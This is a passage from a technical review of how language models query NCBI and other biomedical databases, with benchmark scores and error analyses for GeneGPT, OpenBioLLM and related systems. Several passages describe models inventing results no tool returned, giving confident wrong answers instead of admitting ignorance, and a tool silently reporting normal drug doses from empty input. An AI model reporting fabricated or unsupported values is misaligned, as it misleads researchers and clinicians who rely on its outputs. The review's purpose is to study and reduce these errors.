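# Language models that call biomedical databases and software: wrong parameters, invented results and the use of specialised tools

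## How a language model queries a biomedical database

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It can explain what a gene is, summarise a paper or write working code. Biologists and clinicians also want specific facts from it, such as which chromosome a genetic variant is on. Public databases hold those facts, and since 2023 researchers have been connecting language models to them and to the software that scientists use to analyse sequences, molecules and medical images. The model writes a request, a program sends it, and the model uses the result to write an answer. This prevents some errors but introduces others. The request can contain the wrong record number, the reply can be incomplete, and the model can report a value that no database returned.

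### Why a model cannot recite the records

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts its training text well, rather than storing records to look up later. The model learns a fact well when thousands of documents repeat it, but learns little or nothing of a fact that appears in only one database entry. The form of an answer is much easier to learn than its content. Any genetics text shows that chromosomes have names like "chr8", so a model can produce a name in that form for a variant that its training text never mentioned. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, attribute this problem to language models having no built-in way to consult a source of truth.

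Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, put 1,600 genomics questions to ten configurations of language models and graded 48,000 answers by hand. Some questions asked for the location of a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a place in the genome where people differ by one DNA letter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, got almost all of these wrong from memory, and web browsing hardly helped. But browsing raised its accuracy from 1% to 99% when the task was to convert database codes for genes into gene names. Shang and colleagues think this is probably because gene names appear all over the web, while many SNPs are rare variants that hardly any page mentions. When they connected GPT-4o to the databases of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the US government's main store of genetic data, it answered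 every SNP location question correctly.

Newer models presumably remember more, but it seems unlikely that any model could remember enough, because NCBI's variant numbers already exceed 1.4 billion and almost nobody has written about most of those variants. Models also don't reliably admit what they don't know. Shang and colleagues found that models often declined to locate a raw DNA sequence in a genome, but when asked to convert a gene name, they seldom declined and instead gave confident wrong answers.

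A tool call lets a language model look up a fact instead of recalling it from memory. The model writes a structured request, and a program executes it. The request names a function, which determines what the program does, and includes parameters, the named inputs that specify which database to search, which record to open and how to format the reply. GeneGPT, which Jin and colleagues built, uses a minimal version of this mechanism. The model writes a web address containing the function and its parameters, followed by an arrow. When a supervising program detects the arrow, it pauses the model, sends the address to NCBI and pastes the raw reply into the text. The model then continues writing, either with another call or with its answer. It never accesses the database directly, and nothing in the mechanism forces what it writes next to agree with the reply. Many other systems add a wrapper,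 a layer of code between the model and the database's interface that controls what the model can request and see.

### The databases

Entrez is NCBI's search system, which by Jin and colleagues' count covers 38 databases of genes, proteins, variants, diseases and other subjects. Programs reach it through the E-utilities, nine functions at fixed web addresses. The function `esearch` takes search terms and returns the identifiers of matching records, the codes under which the database files them. Given identifiers, `esummary` returns short summaries and `efetch` returns full records. A program therefore usually makes one call to find a record's identifier and another to retrieve the record.

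BLAST, which NCBI also runs, takes a DNA or protein sequence and finds the most similar sequences in a database. It needs two calls as well, one to submit the sequence and get a request ID, and another to retrieve the result with that ID. Ensembl is a separate catalogue of genomes and genes with its own identifiers (ENSG00000215251 is its identifier for the gene officially named FASTKD5), and UniProt catalogues proteins and their functions. These sources change at different times, so two correct lookups of the same gene can disagree. MyGene.info merges their data, and its documentation page *Gene annotation data* lists a weekly snapshot for NCBI's gene data but an update for Ensembl and UniProt only when either publishes a new release.

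### One question, call by call

Jin and colleagues use the question "What is the function of the gene associated with SNP rs983419152?" to introduce multi-step questions, in which one lookup supplies the input of the next. The model has to find the gene before it can look up the gene's function. If it follows the search-then-fetch pattern exactly, it makes four calls, two for each lookup.

| Call | Function | Database | Input | Return format | What the model needs from the reply |
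|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `esearch` | `db=snp` | `term=rs983419152` | `retmode=json` | the variant's record number |
| 2 | `esummary` | `db=snp` | `id=983419152` | `retmode=json` | the name of the associated gene, LINC02055 |
| 3 | `esearch` | `db=gene` | `term=LINC02055` | `retmode=json` | the gene's record number |
| 4 | `esummary` | `db=gene` | `id=` the number from call 3 | `retmode=json` | what the gene does |

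The database returns its results as JSON, a plain-text format in which every value has a label, so that a program or a model can pick out the one it needs.

Calls 1 and 3 are unnecessary. A variant's record number is its rs number without the letters, and the variant's summary already contains the gene's number. In the reply that Jin and colleagues print for another variant, rs1217074595, the `genes` field holds both the name LINC01270 and the `gene_id` 284751. NCBI uses the same gene identifiers throughout its databases, according to its *Gene Help* (2005), so the number from call 2 can go straight into call 4. GeneGPT took this shortcut on a question about rs1241371358, passing on gene number 10233 from the first reply, although no example in its prompt showed this step.

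In a copy of the GeneGPT test data on Hugging Face, the expected result for rs983419152 lists the gene as LINC02055 and gives its function only as "ncRNA". This means that the gene produces an RNA that cells do not translate into protein.

### Where the calls go wrong

Language models answer much more accurately with access to a database, but they still make mistakes. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, a layer that retrieves database facts before the model answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56% to 80% on questions linking genes to diseases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 33% to 77%. The gap between the two models shrank from 23 percentage points to 3, but about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. The worked example could go wrong in at least seven ways.

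Before setting any parameters, the model has to pick a tool, and it can pick the wrong one. It might send a variant number to BLAST, which accepts only sequences, or skip the lookup and answer from memory. Jin and colleagues saw GeneGPT pick the wrong tool only in questions about diseases, where it searched for a disease name in the Gene database instead of in OMIM, the catalogue of genetic disorders.

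Leaving out a parameter can return the wrong record instead of an error. All four calls need `db`, and NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010) gives PubMed, the index of biomedical articles, as the default when it is absent. Suppose a model correctly finds gene number 10233 and then leaves out `db=gene`. The request is now for PubMed article 10233. PubMed holds articles with numbers that low (one of NCBI's examples fetches number 9997), so the model will probably get a summary of an unrelated paper.

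NCBI's server generally ignores inappropriate parameters, according to the *EUtilities Reference Guide*. Some of GeneGPT's summary calls included a sorting parameter that NCBI documents only for searches, apparently without harm. But if a model adds an invented parameter such as `species=human` to a gene search, the search may well cover all species, with no sign that the filter was ignored.

A model can also give the right parameter the wrong value. Jin and colleagues report that GeneGPT passed `id=rs397784008` to a function that required the number without the letters. Confusing species is a subtler error. A search of Gene for LMP10, one of the demonstrations in GeneGPT's prompt, returns three records: the human gene, its mouse counterpart and a retired entry that points to the human one. A model that passes the mouse number to the next call gets a valid record for the wrong animal. Official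 documentation can also mislead a model that follows it. The National Library of Medicine's *The 9 E-utilities and Associated Parameters* lists a limit of 100,000 record numbers per search, whereas the reference chapter from NCBI, part of the same library, lists 10,000.

The reply can be incomplete even when every parameter is right. `esearch` lists only the first 20 matches unless the call asks for more. A sample reply from NCBI contains a total of 255,147 matching records but lists only 20 of them. A program can check the total, but a model looking for a list of records may treat those 20 as the complete set. `esearch` can also sort matches differently from NCBI's website, so the model may not receive the same 20 records that a scientist would see on screen.

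A model can misread a complete reply. The summary of rs1217074595 gives two positions on chromosome 20, one for the current version of the human reference genome and one for the previous version. A model that copies the second reports an outdated coordinate, even though its source is real. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics*, warn of a broader form of this problem, in which a system cites a real source but applies it to the wrong organism or database release. All of GeneGPT's errors on questions like the worked example came from misreading. Asked about a variant in the gene SEPTIN11, for example, the model named the protein's family but left out the cell functions that the record also describes, and it received half a mark.

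Finally, the model can invent the answer. A value that the model states as a result although no tool returned it is a fabrication, one kind of hallucination. The worked question carries this risk because its answer, "ncRNA", gives little information about function, and a model can easily write a plausible sentence about gene regulation instead. The same risk arises when a search returns nothing. Jin and colleagues give the example of AC093802.1, a gene that the Gene database does not list, so a correct search returns no results. The model should report that the search found nothing.

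### Errors that stop the call and errors that do not

Errors matter less in practice when the model can detect them. A misspelt function name or an unreadable file normally produces an error message, and the model can react to it. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes a hypothetical analysis of patient DNA in which an alignment program rejects an index file of the wrong format, and the model rebuilds the file and resumes without help. The example is not a measured result, but current systems routinely make this sort of repair.

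No such repair happens when a call returns plausible wrong data, as with the unrelated PubMed article, the mouse gene or the first 20 records of 255,147. An error is a silent failure when the call appears to succeed but the reply is incomplete or altered without warning. Corpas and colleagues describe a clinically important example in ClawBio, an open library of genomics routines for AI systems. One of its tools received an input file containing no genetic data and returned "all-normal" results, with recommended doses for 51 drugs. After an outside biologist found the fault, the maintainers changed the tool so that it now halts with an explicit file-format error, which a model or a person can notice.

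### How errors compound

Suppose that each call in the four-call route is right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the model would fail on nearly one question in five. The two-call shortcut would succeed about 90% of the time, and a chain of ten calls about 60%.

Real errors are not independent, partly because they cluster by type of question. Jin and colleagues counted 38 cases of a right tool called with wrong parameter values, and 30 of them came from a single task, which asked for the other names of the gene containing a given DNA sequence. Such clustering tends to help a chain of calls, because several errors on the same question spoil only that question. If each of four calls is right on 95% of questions, the share of questions with all four right can range from 80%, when no two errors fall on the same question,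 to 95%, when they always do. Independent errors would give 81%, near the bottom of that range.

Errors also carry over from one call to the next. If call 2 returns the wrong gene, calls 3 and 4 can be correctly formed and still return the wrong function, so it makes little sense to judge their accuracy separately. But if half of all errors stop the call and the model fixes every one of those, effective accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5% for each call, and from 81% to about 90% for the four-call chain. Making more errors stop the call, instead of silently returning a wrong result, may therefore help as much as using a better model.

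### One model or a coordinator

Systems divide this work in two broad ways. In the first, which GeneGPT uses, a single general model reads the question, chooses the database, writes each call, reads each reply and composes the answer. In the second, a general model acts as coordinator (sometimes called a router) and chooses which tool or specialised model handles each step. A specialised tool here is a database, a program or a narrowly trained model that does one kind of task. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 115 studies, presents a version of the second design as the general workflow of a biological AI agent. A planning component splits the query into steps, specialised components carry them out and share their intermediate results, and an evaluation module checks the output.

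Entrez syntax, BLAST tickets and species filters are easy to get wrong. A specialist component that handles only one of them should get its parameters right more often than a single model, which needs the documentation for every tool in its prompt and has to keep their rules apart. But the coordinator that assigns steps to the specialists can choose the wrong one, lose a detail such as the species when it hands over a step, or misread the result. If a single model gets each call right 95% of the time and a coordinator picks the right specialist 98% of the time, the specialist must be right about 97% of the time to match the single model, even if no detail is lost in the handover.

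Whether specialists meet that standard is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. Eight systems and benchmarks, most of them biomedical, provide evidence on whether a general model that coordinates specialised tools makes fewer of these errors than one model working alone, when coordination errors are also counted.

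## GeneGPT: one model calling the NCBI databases

GeneGPT uses a single model, with no coordinator or specialists, which makes it a useful baseline for later systems. Jin and colleagues at the National Library of Medicine posted it in April 2023 and published it in the journal *Bioinformatics* in 2024. As far as they knew, nobody had yet connected a language model to the web interfaces of a specialised field. They built it on Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on program code, because a code model should be good at writing web addresses and reading raw database replies. Codex also accepted the longest input of any model then available, about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They did not fine-tune Codex, which instead learned the task from instructions and examples in its prompt (in-context learning).

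### The prompt and the loop

GeneGPT's prompt begins with an instruction to answer genomics questions using NCBI's interfaces. Two short passages of documentation follow, one on the E-utilities and one on BLAST. Each gives a web address with placeholders for the parameters and explains which call to make first. The next part has four demonstrations, each a complete solution to a sample question. They find a gene's official name from an alias, the gene associated with a SNP, the genes related to a disease, and the position of a DNA sequence in the human genome. Each demonstration contains the real web addresses in square brackets, each followed by an arrow and NCBI's reply, and then the answer. The new question goes at the end.

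Whenever Codex writes an arrow, the supervising program sends the last web address before it to NCBI and adds the reply to the text, so the next call can use it. When Codex produces a blank line, the program ends the run and extracts the text after the word "Answer".

The program never checks a call before sending it, but it sometimes changes the text the model receives. BLAST responds to the first request with a web page, and the program extracts the request ID from it. Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found that GeneGPT's code cuts off long text to stay within the model's limit, and that this sometimes discarded information the model needed. If nothing marks the cut, the program causes a silent failure even though NCBI sent a complete reply.

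### Scores on GeneTuring

Wenpin Hou and Zhicheng Ji released the GeneTuring benchmark in March 2023. It has 12 tasks of 50 questions each, and Jin and colleagues used the nine tasks that relate to NCBI's data, 450 questions in all. They compared GeneGPT with several models, including ChatGPT, which answered from memory, and the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose language model read web pages before answering.

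| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT, full prompt | GeneGPT, two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name for a gene alias | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gene name for an Ensembl identifier | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gene associated with a SNP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome of a SNP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
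| Genes related to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Position of a DNA sequence in the human genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Species a DNA sequence comes from | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

GeneGPT's headline score of 0.83 comes from a shortened prompt with only two demonstrations, which Jin and colleagues chose after experiments on these same questions. The full prompt's score of 0.80 is therefore fairer, although GeneGPT leads Bing by a wide margin with either prompt. The grading probably understates this lead, because Hou and Ji graded the other models by hand and may have accepted near matches, whereas GeneGPT's answers had to match exactly on most tasks. However, GeneGPT had the advantage of worked examples, since the full prompt demonstrates four of the nine tasks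 and the other models were given none.

Bing beat both versions of GeneGPT on one task, finding the genes related to a disease. Jin and colleagues think this is because many web pages discuss what genes do and which diseases they affect. ChatGPT's own best scores were on the two tasks about gene function, presumably because its training text covered the same subjects. Bing scored close to zero on questions about SNPs and DNA sequences, which web pages rarely mention individually.

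### Two demonstrations and no manual

Jin and colleagues first removed one part of the prompt at a time to find out which parts mattered. Most removals lowered scores on only one task. Removing the BLAST demonstration lowered scores on both tasks that start from a DNA sequence, but removing the BLAST documentation did not significantly change those scores.

They then tried each part of the prompt alone. With only one of the passages of documentation, GeneGPT failed on every task. With only the gene alias demonstration, it did about as well as with the full prompt on all seven tasks that don't involve BLAST, including six that the demonstration doesn't cover. The BLAST demonstration alone was enough for the other two tasks. The shortened prompt consists of these two demonstrations.

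The experiment shows that the documentation Jin and colleagues print was not enough, but it does not establish that examples teach a model to use a database better than a manual does. GeneGPT sends a call only when the model writes the arrow, which the documentation never mentions. A model that had read only the documentation could therefore have written a perfect web address and still received no reply. The documentation also omits useful settings that appear in the demonstrations, such as `retmode=json` for the return format and `sort=relevance` for the order of matches. A manual that included this information might have done much better.

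The result also depends on the model. Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025), in *Beyond GeneGPT*, tested GeneGPT's method on open models before building OpenBioLLM, an open-source system in which a router assigns work to specialised agents. With the shortened prompt, the average score of a model with 32 billion parameters (here, the internal numbers adjusted in training) fell from 0.84 to 0.47, while that of a version with 72 billion fell by less than 0.03.

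### GeneHop: questions with several steps

GeneTuring questions need only one step of reasoning, so Jin and colleagues wrote a second benchmark, GeneHop, with three multi-step tasks of 50 questions each. The first asks for the function of the gene associated with a SNP, as in the worked example of rs983419152. The others ask for the chromosome locations of the genes related to a disease, and for the other names of the gene that contains a given DNA sequence. Each prompt ends with an instruction to break the question into sub-questions and solve them step by step.

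To answer a question about the locations of the genes related to cleft palate with ankyloglossia (tongue-tie), GeneGPT searched OMIM for the disease and got record 303400. It requested the record's summary, which gave the name CPX, then searched the Gene database for CPX and received 20 record numbers. It requested all 20 summaries and gave the correct location, Xq21.1. This took four calls, although no demonstration in the prompt has more than two.

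GeneGPT averaged 0.50 on GeneHop and Bing averaged 0.24. GeneGPT scored 0.55 on SNP gene function, 0.67 on disease gene location and 0.28 on sequence aliases. Bing scored 0.71 on the disease task and zero on the others. Its correct disease answers came mostly from web pages that listed the disease and the location together, so it didn't have to chain lookups. Bing's small lead on this task may also reflect grading, since Jin and colleagues accepted "17q21" from Bing when the correct answer was "17q21.2" but required an exact match from GeneGPT.

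These figures come from the 2023 preprint. Chen and colleagues also quote 0.50 in their text, but in their tables they give GeneGPT scores of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.35, which average 0.54. They don't explain the difference. On either set of figures, GeneGPT lost almost half the marks.

### Where the errors came from

Jin and colleagues read every wrong or partly wrong answer and assigned it to one of five error types. They classified 101 answers on GeneTuring and 85 on GeneHop.

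| What went wrong | GeneTuring (450 questions) | GeneHop (150 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, or no tool | 15 | 4 |
| Right tool, wrong parameter value | 1 | 37 |
| Model missed the answer in the reply | 10 | 38 |
| Right call, but the reply did not contain the answer | 27 | 5 |
| Other | 48 | 1 |
| Total | 101 | 85 |

On single-step questions, the only wrong parameter value was the rs number passed with its "rs" prefix. Missing data caused many more errors, including all 17 on the task of naming a gene's chromosome. GeneTuring takes the genes for that task from GENCODE, a separate catalogue, and NCBI's Gene database lacks some of them, so a better model making the same calls would also have received empty replies.

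Of the 48 "other" errors, 42 come from locating DNA sequences in the human genome. The task's score of 0.44 fits one exact answer, 42 answers with the right chromosome but the wrong position (half a mark each), and seven complete failures. Jin and colleagues attribute the wrong positions to the fact that GeneTuring does not specify a version of the genome. Its answers use the version called hg38, according to Shang and colleagues' description of the benchmark. GeneGPT's prompt directs BLAST to NCBI's general nucleotide collection, `nt`, which contains many versions. The model copied this parameter from its prompt, so it got a valid position in a different version of the genome.

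The BLAST demonstration has the same fault. Its final answer is chr15:91950805-91950932, but none of the five matches in the printed reply gives this position. Three place the sequence near positions 72 million, 86 million and 90 million in other versions of chromosome 15, and the other two are records far too short to contain the stated position. Jin and colleagues presumably took the answer from GeneTuring's answer key. The example therefore shows the model how to finish with a value that no tool returned, which would count as fabrication if the model did it. They don't report how often GeneGPT's wrong positions appeared somewhere in the BLAST reply, so it is unclear whether the example led the model to invent positions.

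The 15 errors in which GeneGPT used the wrong tool instead of searching OMIM also seem to come from the prompt. The error counts match the scores of the shortened prompt, which never mentions OMIM because it has no documentation and no disease demonstration. The full prompt mentions OMIM and scored 0.76 on this task, compared with 0.66 for the shortened prompt.

Wrong parameter values became common on GeneHop, where 30 of the 37 came from the sequence alias task and the other seven from the disease task. The SNP gene function task also needs two lookups but produced none, so adding a step doesn't always lead to bad parameters. In that task, the model can copy the gene's record number from the first reply. In the sequence alias task, the first reply comes from BLAST and contains descriptions of matching sequences and positions in them, so the model has to work out which gene to search for.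 No demonstration shows this step. That is probably why so many calls failed there, although Jin and colleagues print no example of the 30.

All 29 errors on SNP gene function were misreadings, and many were small. The score was 0.55 with 21 answers fully correct, so about 13 of the 29 must have earned half a mark.

None of the five error types covers fabrication. When a search for a gene returns nothing, a model can say so or name a plausible chromosome, and both answers score zero on GeneTuring. The table shows that GeneGPT was in roughly this position on 27 questions, but not how it answered them.

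### After Codex

OpenAI deprecated Codex in 2023, according to Abedini and colleagues, and had shut it down by 2024, according to Chen and colleagues. Jin and colleagues posted GeneGPT's answers with their code, so anyone can recompute the scores, but nobody can run the original system again. A version on GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, had an average score of 0.78.

Abedini and colleagues rebuilt GeneGPT on GPT-4o-mini, a newer and generally more capable model, and the scores fell. The arrow loop averaged 0.67 across the nine tasks, and the score for locating sequences in the human genome dropped from 0.42 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.07. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write its calls in the format the program expected, even with explicit instructions, and it sometimes got stuck in a loop without reaching an answer. These failures are weak evidence of how well the model knows the databases.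 Codex was built to continue a text in the pattern it had seen, while GPT-4o-mini is a chat model that tends to reply in its own words.

They also built a version with LangGraph, a software library for connecting models to tools, in which GPT-4o-mini alternated between written reasoning and calls. It averaged 0.78, about 10 points more than the arrow loop with the same model. Format errors were no longer the main problem. Most of the remaining errors came from data missing at NCBI and from long replies that made the model lose track of the question.

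*Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that GeneGPT's method scored lower with smaller models because they built web addresses incorrectly or failed to read the returned records. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, GeneGPT's prompts still raised GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini above their unaided scores on the disease task, although the study's own retrieval layer did better.

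### GeneTuring on newer models

The 2025 edition of GeneTuring, from Shang and colleagues, has 16 tasks of 100 questions each. The best performer was SeqSnap, their version of GPT-4o connected to NCBI's databases. It correctly answered every question about the location of a SNP, the gene associated with a SNP, and the DNA sequence at a given position. It also found the right chromosome for 92% of human DNA sequences and the right species for 85% of sequences from several organisms. GeneGPT, running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, came close on the last two tasks, with 91% and 84%.

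GeneGPT's rise from 0.44 to 91% on human sequences overstates its improvement, because the new edition of the benchmark asks only for the chromosome. By that standard, the Codex version had already got about 43 of 50 right, or 86%.

Shang and colleagues also changed the overall score to deduct a point for an entirely wrong answer but nothing for admitting ignorance. This is a sensible incentive, but their measure of hallucination includes every answer that scored zero, so it combines invented values with misreadings of a real record.

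SeqSnap first has GPT-4o sort each question into a category, then sends sequences to BLAST, SNP questions to the SNP database and genome positions to `efetch`. Shang and colleagues describe no route for looking up gene names, which seems to have lowered its scores on tasks that need one. In a comparison in *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026), SeqSnap scored 0 on converting Ensembl identifiers to gene names and 0.26 on gene aliases. GeneGPT had scored 1.00 and 0.84 on the 50-question versions of these tasks. GeneGPT could send any question to the Gene database, whereas SeqSnap probably answered these from GPT-4o's memory.

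### Results from 2026

The 2026 systems divide the work further. Abedini and colleagues followed their rebuild with GenomAgent, in which one agent classifies the question and another sends queries in parallel to NCBI, to HGNC (the official registry of human gene names) and to the genome browser at the University of California, Santa Cruz. If a reply is too long, another agent summarises its structure. If the reply is a web page, an agent writes a short program to extract the data. A final agent combines the results into an answer.

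GenomAgent averaged 0.93 on the nine original tasks, against GeneGPT's 0.83, and cost $2.11 to run instead of $10.06. Much of the gain probably came from the extra databases. On the task of finding a gene's chromosome, where all of GeneGPT's errors came from missing data, GenomAgent scored 0.96 against 0.66. The comparison is also weak because Abedini and colleagues say they applied new partial-credit rules for DNA positions to both systems, but the averages they print for GeneGPT are identical to those in the 2023 preprint. They acknowledge that they can't tell which part of the design produced the gain, because they didn't test the parts separately.

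In August 2026, Abdelsalam and colleagues published a test of GeneGenie on all 1,600 questions of the new edition. A planning model writes a list of calls, a program executes them and a final model writes the answer. The system also uses local copies of three curated databases. With these tools, six models from 2024 and 2025 answered between 952 and 1,158 questions correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 72%. Without tools, none got more than 253. Exact matching exaggerates this gap because it rejects a correct answer with a few extra words. However, two language models also rated the answers produced with tools more than four points higher on a ten-point scale.

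GeneGenie found the right chromosome for 94% of human sequences. It runs BLAST on its own copy of hg38, which removes the mismatch between genome versions that had greatly lowered GeneGPT's scores. On several simple lookups, though, it did worse than GeneGPT did on the older questions. It scored 0.36 on finding a gene's chromosome, 0.47 on finding the genes related to a disease, and 0.03 on deciding whether a gene codes for a protein, a task on which GeneGPT with two demonstrations had a perfect score. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous annotations in the Gene database and prompts that don't handle genes with both coding and non-coding forms.

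The disease score may partly reflect a rule in the coordinator. GeneGenie gives its local collection of gene–disease links priority over anything a tool returns, and that collection includes only links with strong evidence. GeneTuring's reference answers come from OMIM, so a gene that OMIM lists and the collection omits can be left out of GeneGenie's answer even if a tool found it.

Wrong parameters also remain a problem. Some GeneGenie queries to the Gene database were too vague and returned the wrong record, and the smaller models sometimes miscopied a long DNA sequence from the question into the call. No later step checks for such mistakes, and a failed call doesn't stop the run, so the final model writes its answer from whatever results it has received.

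## OpenBioLLM: a router in front of specialised agents

Before OpenBioLLM writes an answer, one of its models judges whether the results so far are enough, a check that GeneGenie lacks. OpenBioLLM also allows a better comparison of single-model and routed systems than GeneGenie does, because Chen and colleagues first rebuilt GeneGPT around a single open model and then tested a routed system with models of the same size.

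### GeneGPT with open models

Chen and colleagues replaced Codex with models that anyone can download, so that no company could withdraw them later. They kept GeneGPT's loop and full prompt and tried Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on code. On the first ten questions of each GeneTuring task, Qwen2.5-72B (the version with 72 billion learned parameters) averaged 0.89, slightly above the original GeneGPT's 0.84 on the same questions. Llama 3.1-70B averaged 0.19, and the 8B version could not follow the task.

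Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32B model, averaged 0.32. This is surprising because Jin and colleagues had picked Codex partly for its skill with code. Qwen2.5-Coder could write the web addresses but failed to extract the answers from NCBI's replies, which is one argument for using different models to write the calls and read the results.

### Parameters that the rebuilt version got wrong

Qwen2.5-72B made mistakes too, and several came from how it queried the databases. Asked which chromosome the gene RGS16 is on, it searched the Gene database without `sort=relevance`. The search ran without an error, but irrelevant records moved up the list. Because the calls request only the first five or ten matches, the right record can be missing from the results. The omission of this parameter stems from a mismatch between GeneGPT's documentation and its demonstrations. Qwen2.5-72B rarely left it out, but Chen and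 colleagues found that the mismatch confused smaller models more easily.

Letter case caused another error. When asked for the official symbol of GalNAc-T4, Qwen2.5 ignored the difference in case and answered GALNT4, which has the alias GALNAC-T4. The benchmark's reference answer is POC1B-GALNT4, which has the alias spelled exactly as in the question. A biologist might well accept either answer, so the error is partly due to the benchmark.

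In a similar case, TFA is the official symbol of one gene and an alias of another. Qwen2.5 wrote a correct search and chose the official match, which NCBI listed first, but the question was about the other gene. It is not clear that different parameters would have helped, because the question is ambiguous.

The mismatch between genome versions that had hurt GeneGPT's performance came back. Qwen2.5 consistently found the right chromosome but often gave a position from another version of the genome or from a short cloned piece of DNA.

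Chen and colleagues then improved the prompt. They added `sort=relevance` and `retmode=json` to the documentation and specified the format of the final answer. One gene summary takes 5,659 tokens in JSON and 6,820 in XML, which NCBI returns by default. For GeneHop, they wrote prompts that make the model alternate between reasoning and calls, and that name the field to extract from each reply. With these changes, the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 each scored 0.838 on the full GeneTuring set of 450 questions. The single-model baseline is therefore well tuned, which is unusual in this literature.

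### How the routed system works

OpenBioLLM has three controllers and three tool agents. The controllers are a router that chooses the next agent, an evaluator that judges the results, and a generator that writes the answer. The tool agents handle the E-utilities, BLAST and web search.

The worked example about rs983419152 might run as follows. The router passes the question to the E-utilities agent, which finds the variant's record and the name of the gene. The evaluator reads the question and the results and writes two fields, `next_step` and `reason`. Since the results don't yet include the gene's function, it sends the question back to the router, which calls the E-utilities agent again. Once the evaluator accepts the results, the generator writes the answer, with instructions to cite specific facts and acknowledge any missing information.

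The E-utilities agent fills in a JSON object with the parameters, and a program builds the web address from it. The program always adds `retmode=json` and `sort=relevance`, so the model cannot omit them. It also skips any request whose parameters it has already used, which should prevent the kind of endless loop that GPT-4o-mini got stuck in when Abedini and colleagues rebuilt GeneGPT. The BLAST agent extracts the DNA sequence from the question, and the program accepts its output only if it contains a valid `sequence` field. The program then submits the sequence, waits about ten seconds and requests the result, retrying up to three times. The web search agent returns the top five results from Google.

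Each language model in the system is an ordinary Qwen2.5 model that Chen and colleagues specialised for one job with a short prompt, without fine-tuning.

Fixed defaults are a simple and complete solution to the RGS16 error, and a single model could use them without a router. But a default works only if the right value is the same for every question. The search term, the database and the choice between `efetch` and `esummary` all depend on the question, so the model still has to choose them correctly. A bad default is worse than a model that sometimes makes mistakes, because it is wrong every time. GeneGPT's instruction to search a general DNA collection for human positions had this effect.

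### Scores with models of the same size

Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of the routed system.

| System | GeneTuring | GeneHop |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 32B | 0.838 | 0.597 |
| One model, 72B | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Routed, 14B controllers and 7B agents | 0.799 | 0.431 |
| Routed, 14B controllers and 14B agents | 0.849 | 0.761 |
| Routed, 32B controllers and 14B agents | 0.844 | 0.830 |
| Routed, 32B controllers and 32B agents | 0.848 | 0.793 |

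No single configuration achieved both headline scores of 0.849 and 0.830. In the closest comparison, which uses 32B models throughout, routing raised the GeneTuring score from 0.838 to 0.848. That is a gain of four or five questions out of 450, which could easily be chance. Routing raised the GeneHop score much more, from 0.597 to 0.793, but most of that gain came from one task.

| GeneHop task | One model, 32B | Routed, all 32B |
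|---|---|---|
| Function of the gene associated with a SNP | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Locations of the genes related to a disease | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Other names of the gene containing a DNA sequence | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Without the disease task, the averages would be 0.81 for the single model and about 0.85 for the routed system. The single 32B model's score of 0.17 on that task is strange, because it scored 0.73 on GeneTuring's question about which genes are related to a disease, which is the first part of the task. The 72B model scored 0.54 with the same prompt. The 32B model seems to have failed when it had to go on from the genes to their locations, but Chen and colleagues don't explain why.

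The result with 14B models is in some ways more impressive, because a routed system built from them beat a single 32B model on both benchmarks and slightly beat a single 72B model. The redesign clearly helps if the aim is to run a system on modest hardware, whichever part of it was responsible.

But a router can't make up for agents that write bad calls. With 7B agents, the system scored 0.431 on GeneHop, well below the single 32B model. The three task scores printed for this version average 0.52, so one of the figures must be wrong, but the single model is ahead either way. Replacing the 7B agents with 14B ones, under the same 14B controllers, raised the disease location score from 0.22 to 0.75.

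Increasing the agents' size further, from 14B to 32B, lowered the GeneHop score from 0.830 to 0.793. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger agents skipping steps. On disease questions, the 14B agents looked up the disease, then its genes, then their locations. The 32B agents often tried to get both genes and locations from the disease record in one step, and got incomplete answers. On SNP questions, the 32B agents often stopped at a vague result instead of looking up the gene. The explanation is plausible, but the gap is only five or six questions out of 150, and the larger agents did better on the sequence task.

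The routed system was also faster. According to the project page, *OpenBioLLM*, the average time per question fell from 48.5 to 23.9 seconds on GeneTuring and from 92.4 to 55.0 seconds on GeneHop. Chen and colleagues attribute this to shorter prompts, since a single model has to process every raw reply again each time it continues. The time fell most on SNP gene function, from over 130 seconds to 36.5. That is also the task on which the all-32B system scored worse than the single model, so some of the speedup may come from stopping too early.

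### The errors that remained

Chen and colleagues classified the errors of the version with 32B controllers and 14B agents, using categories close to those of Jin and colleagues.

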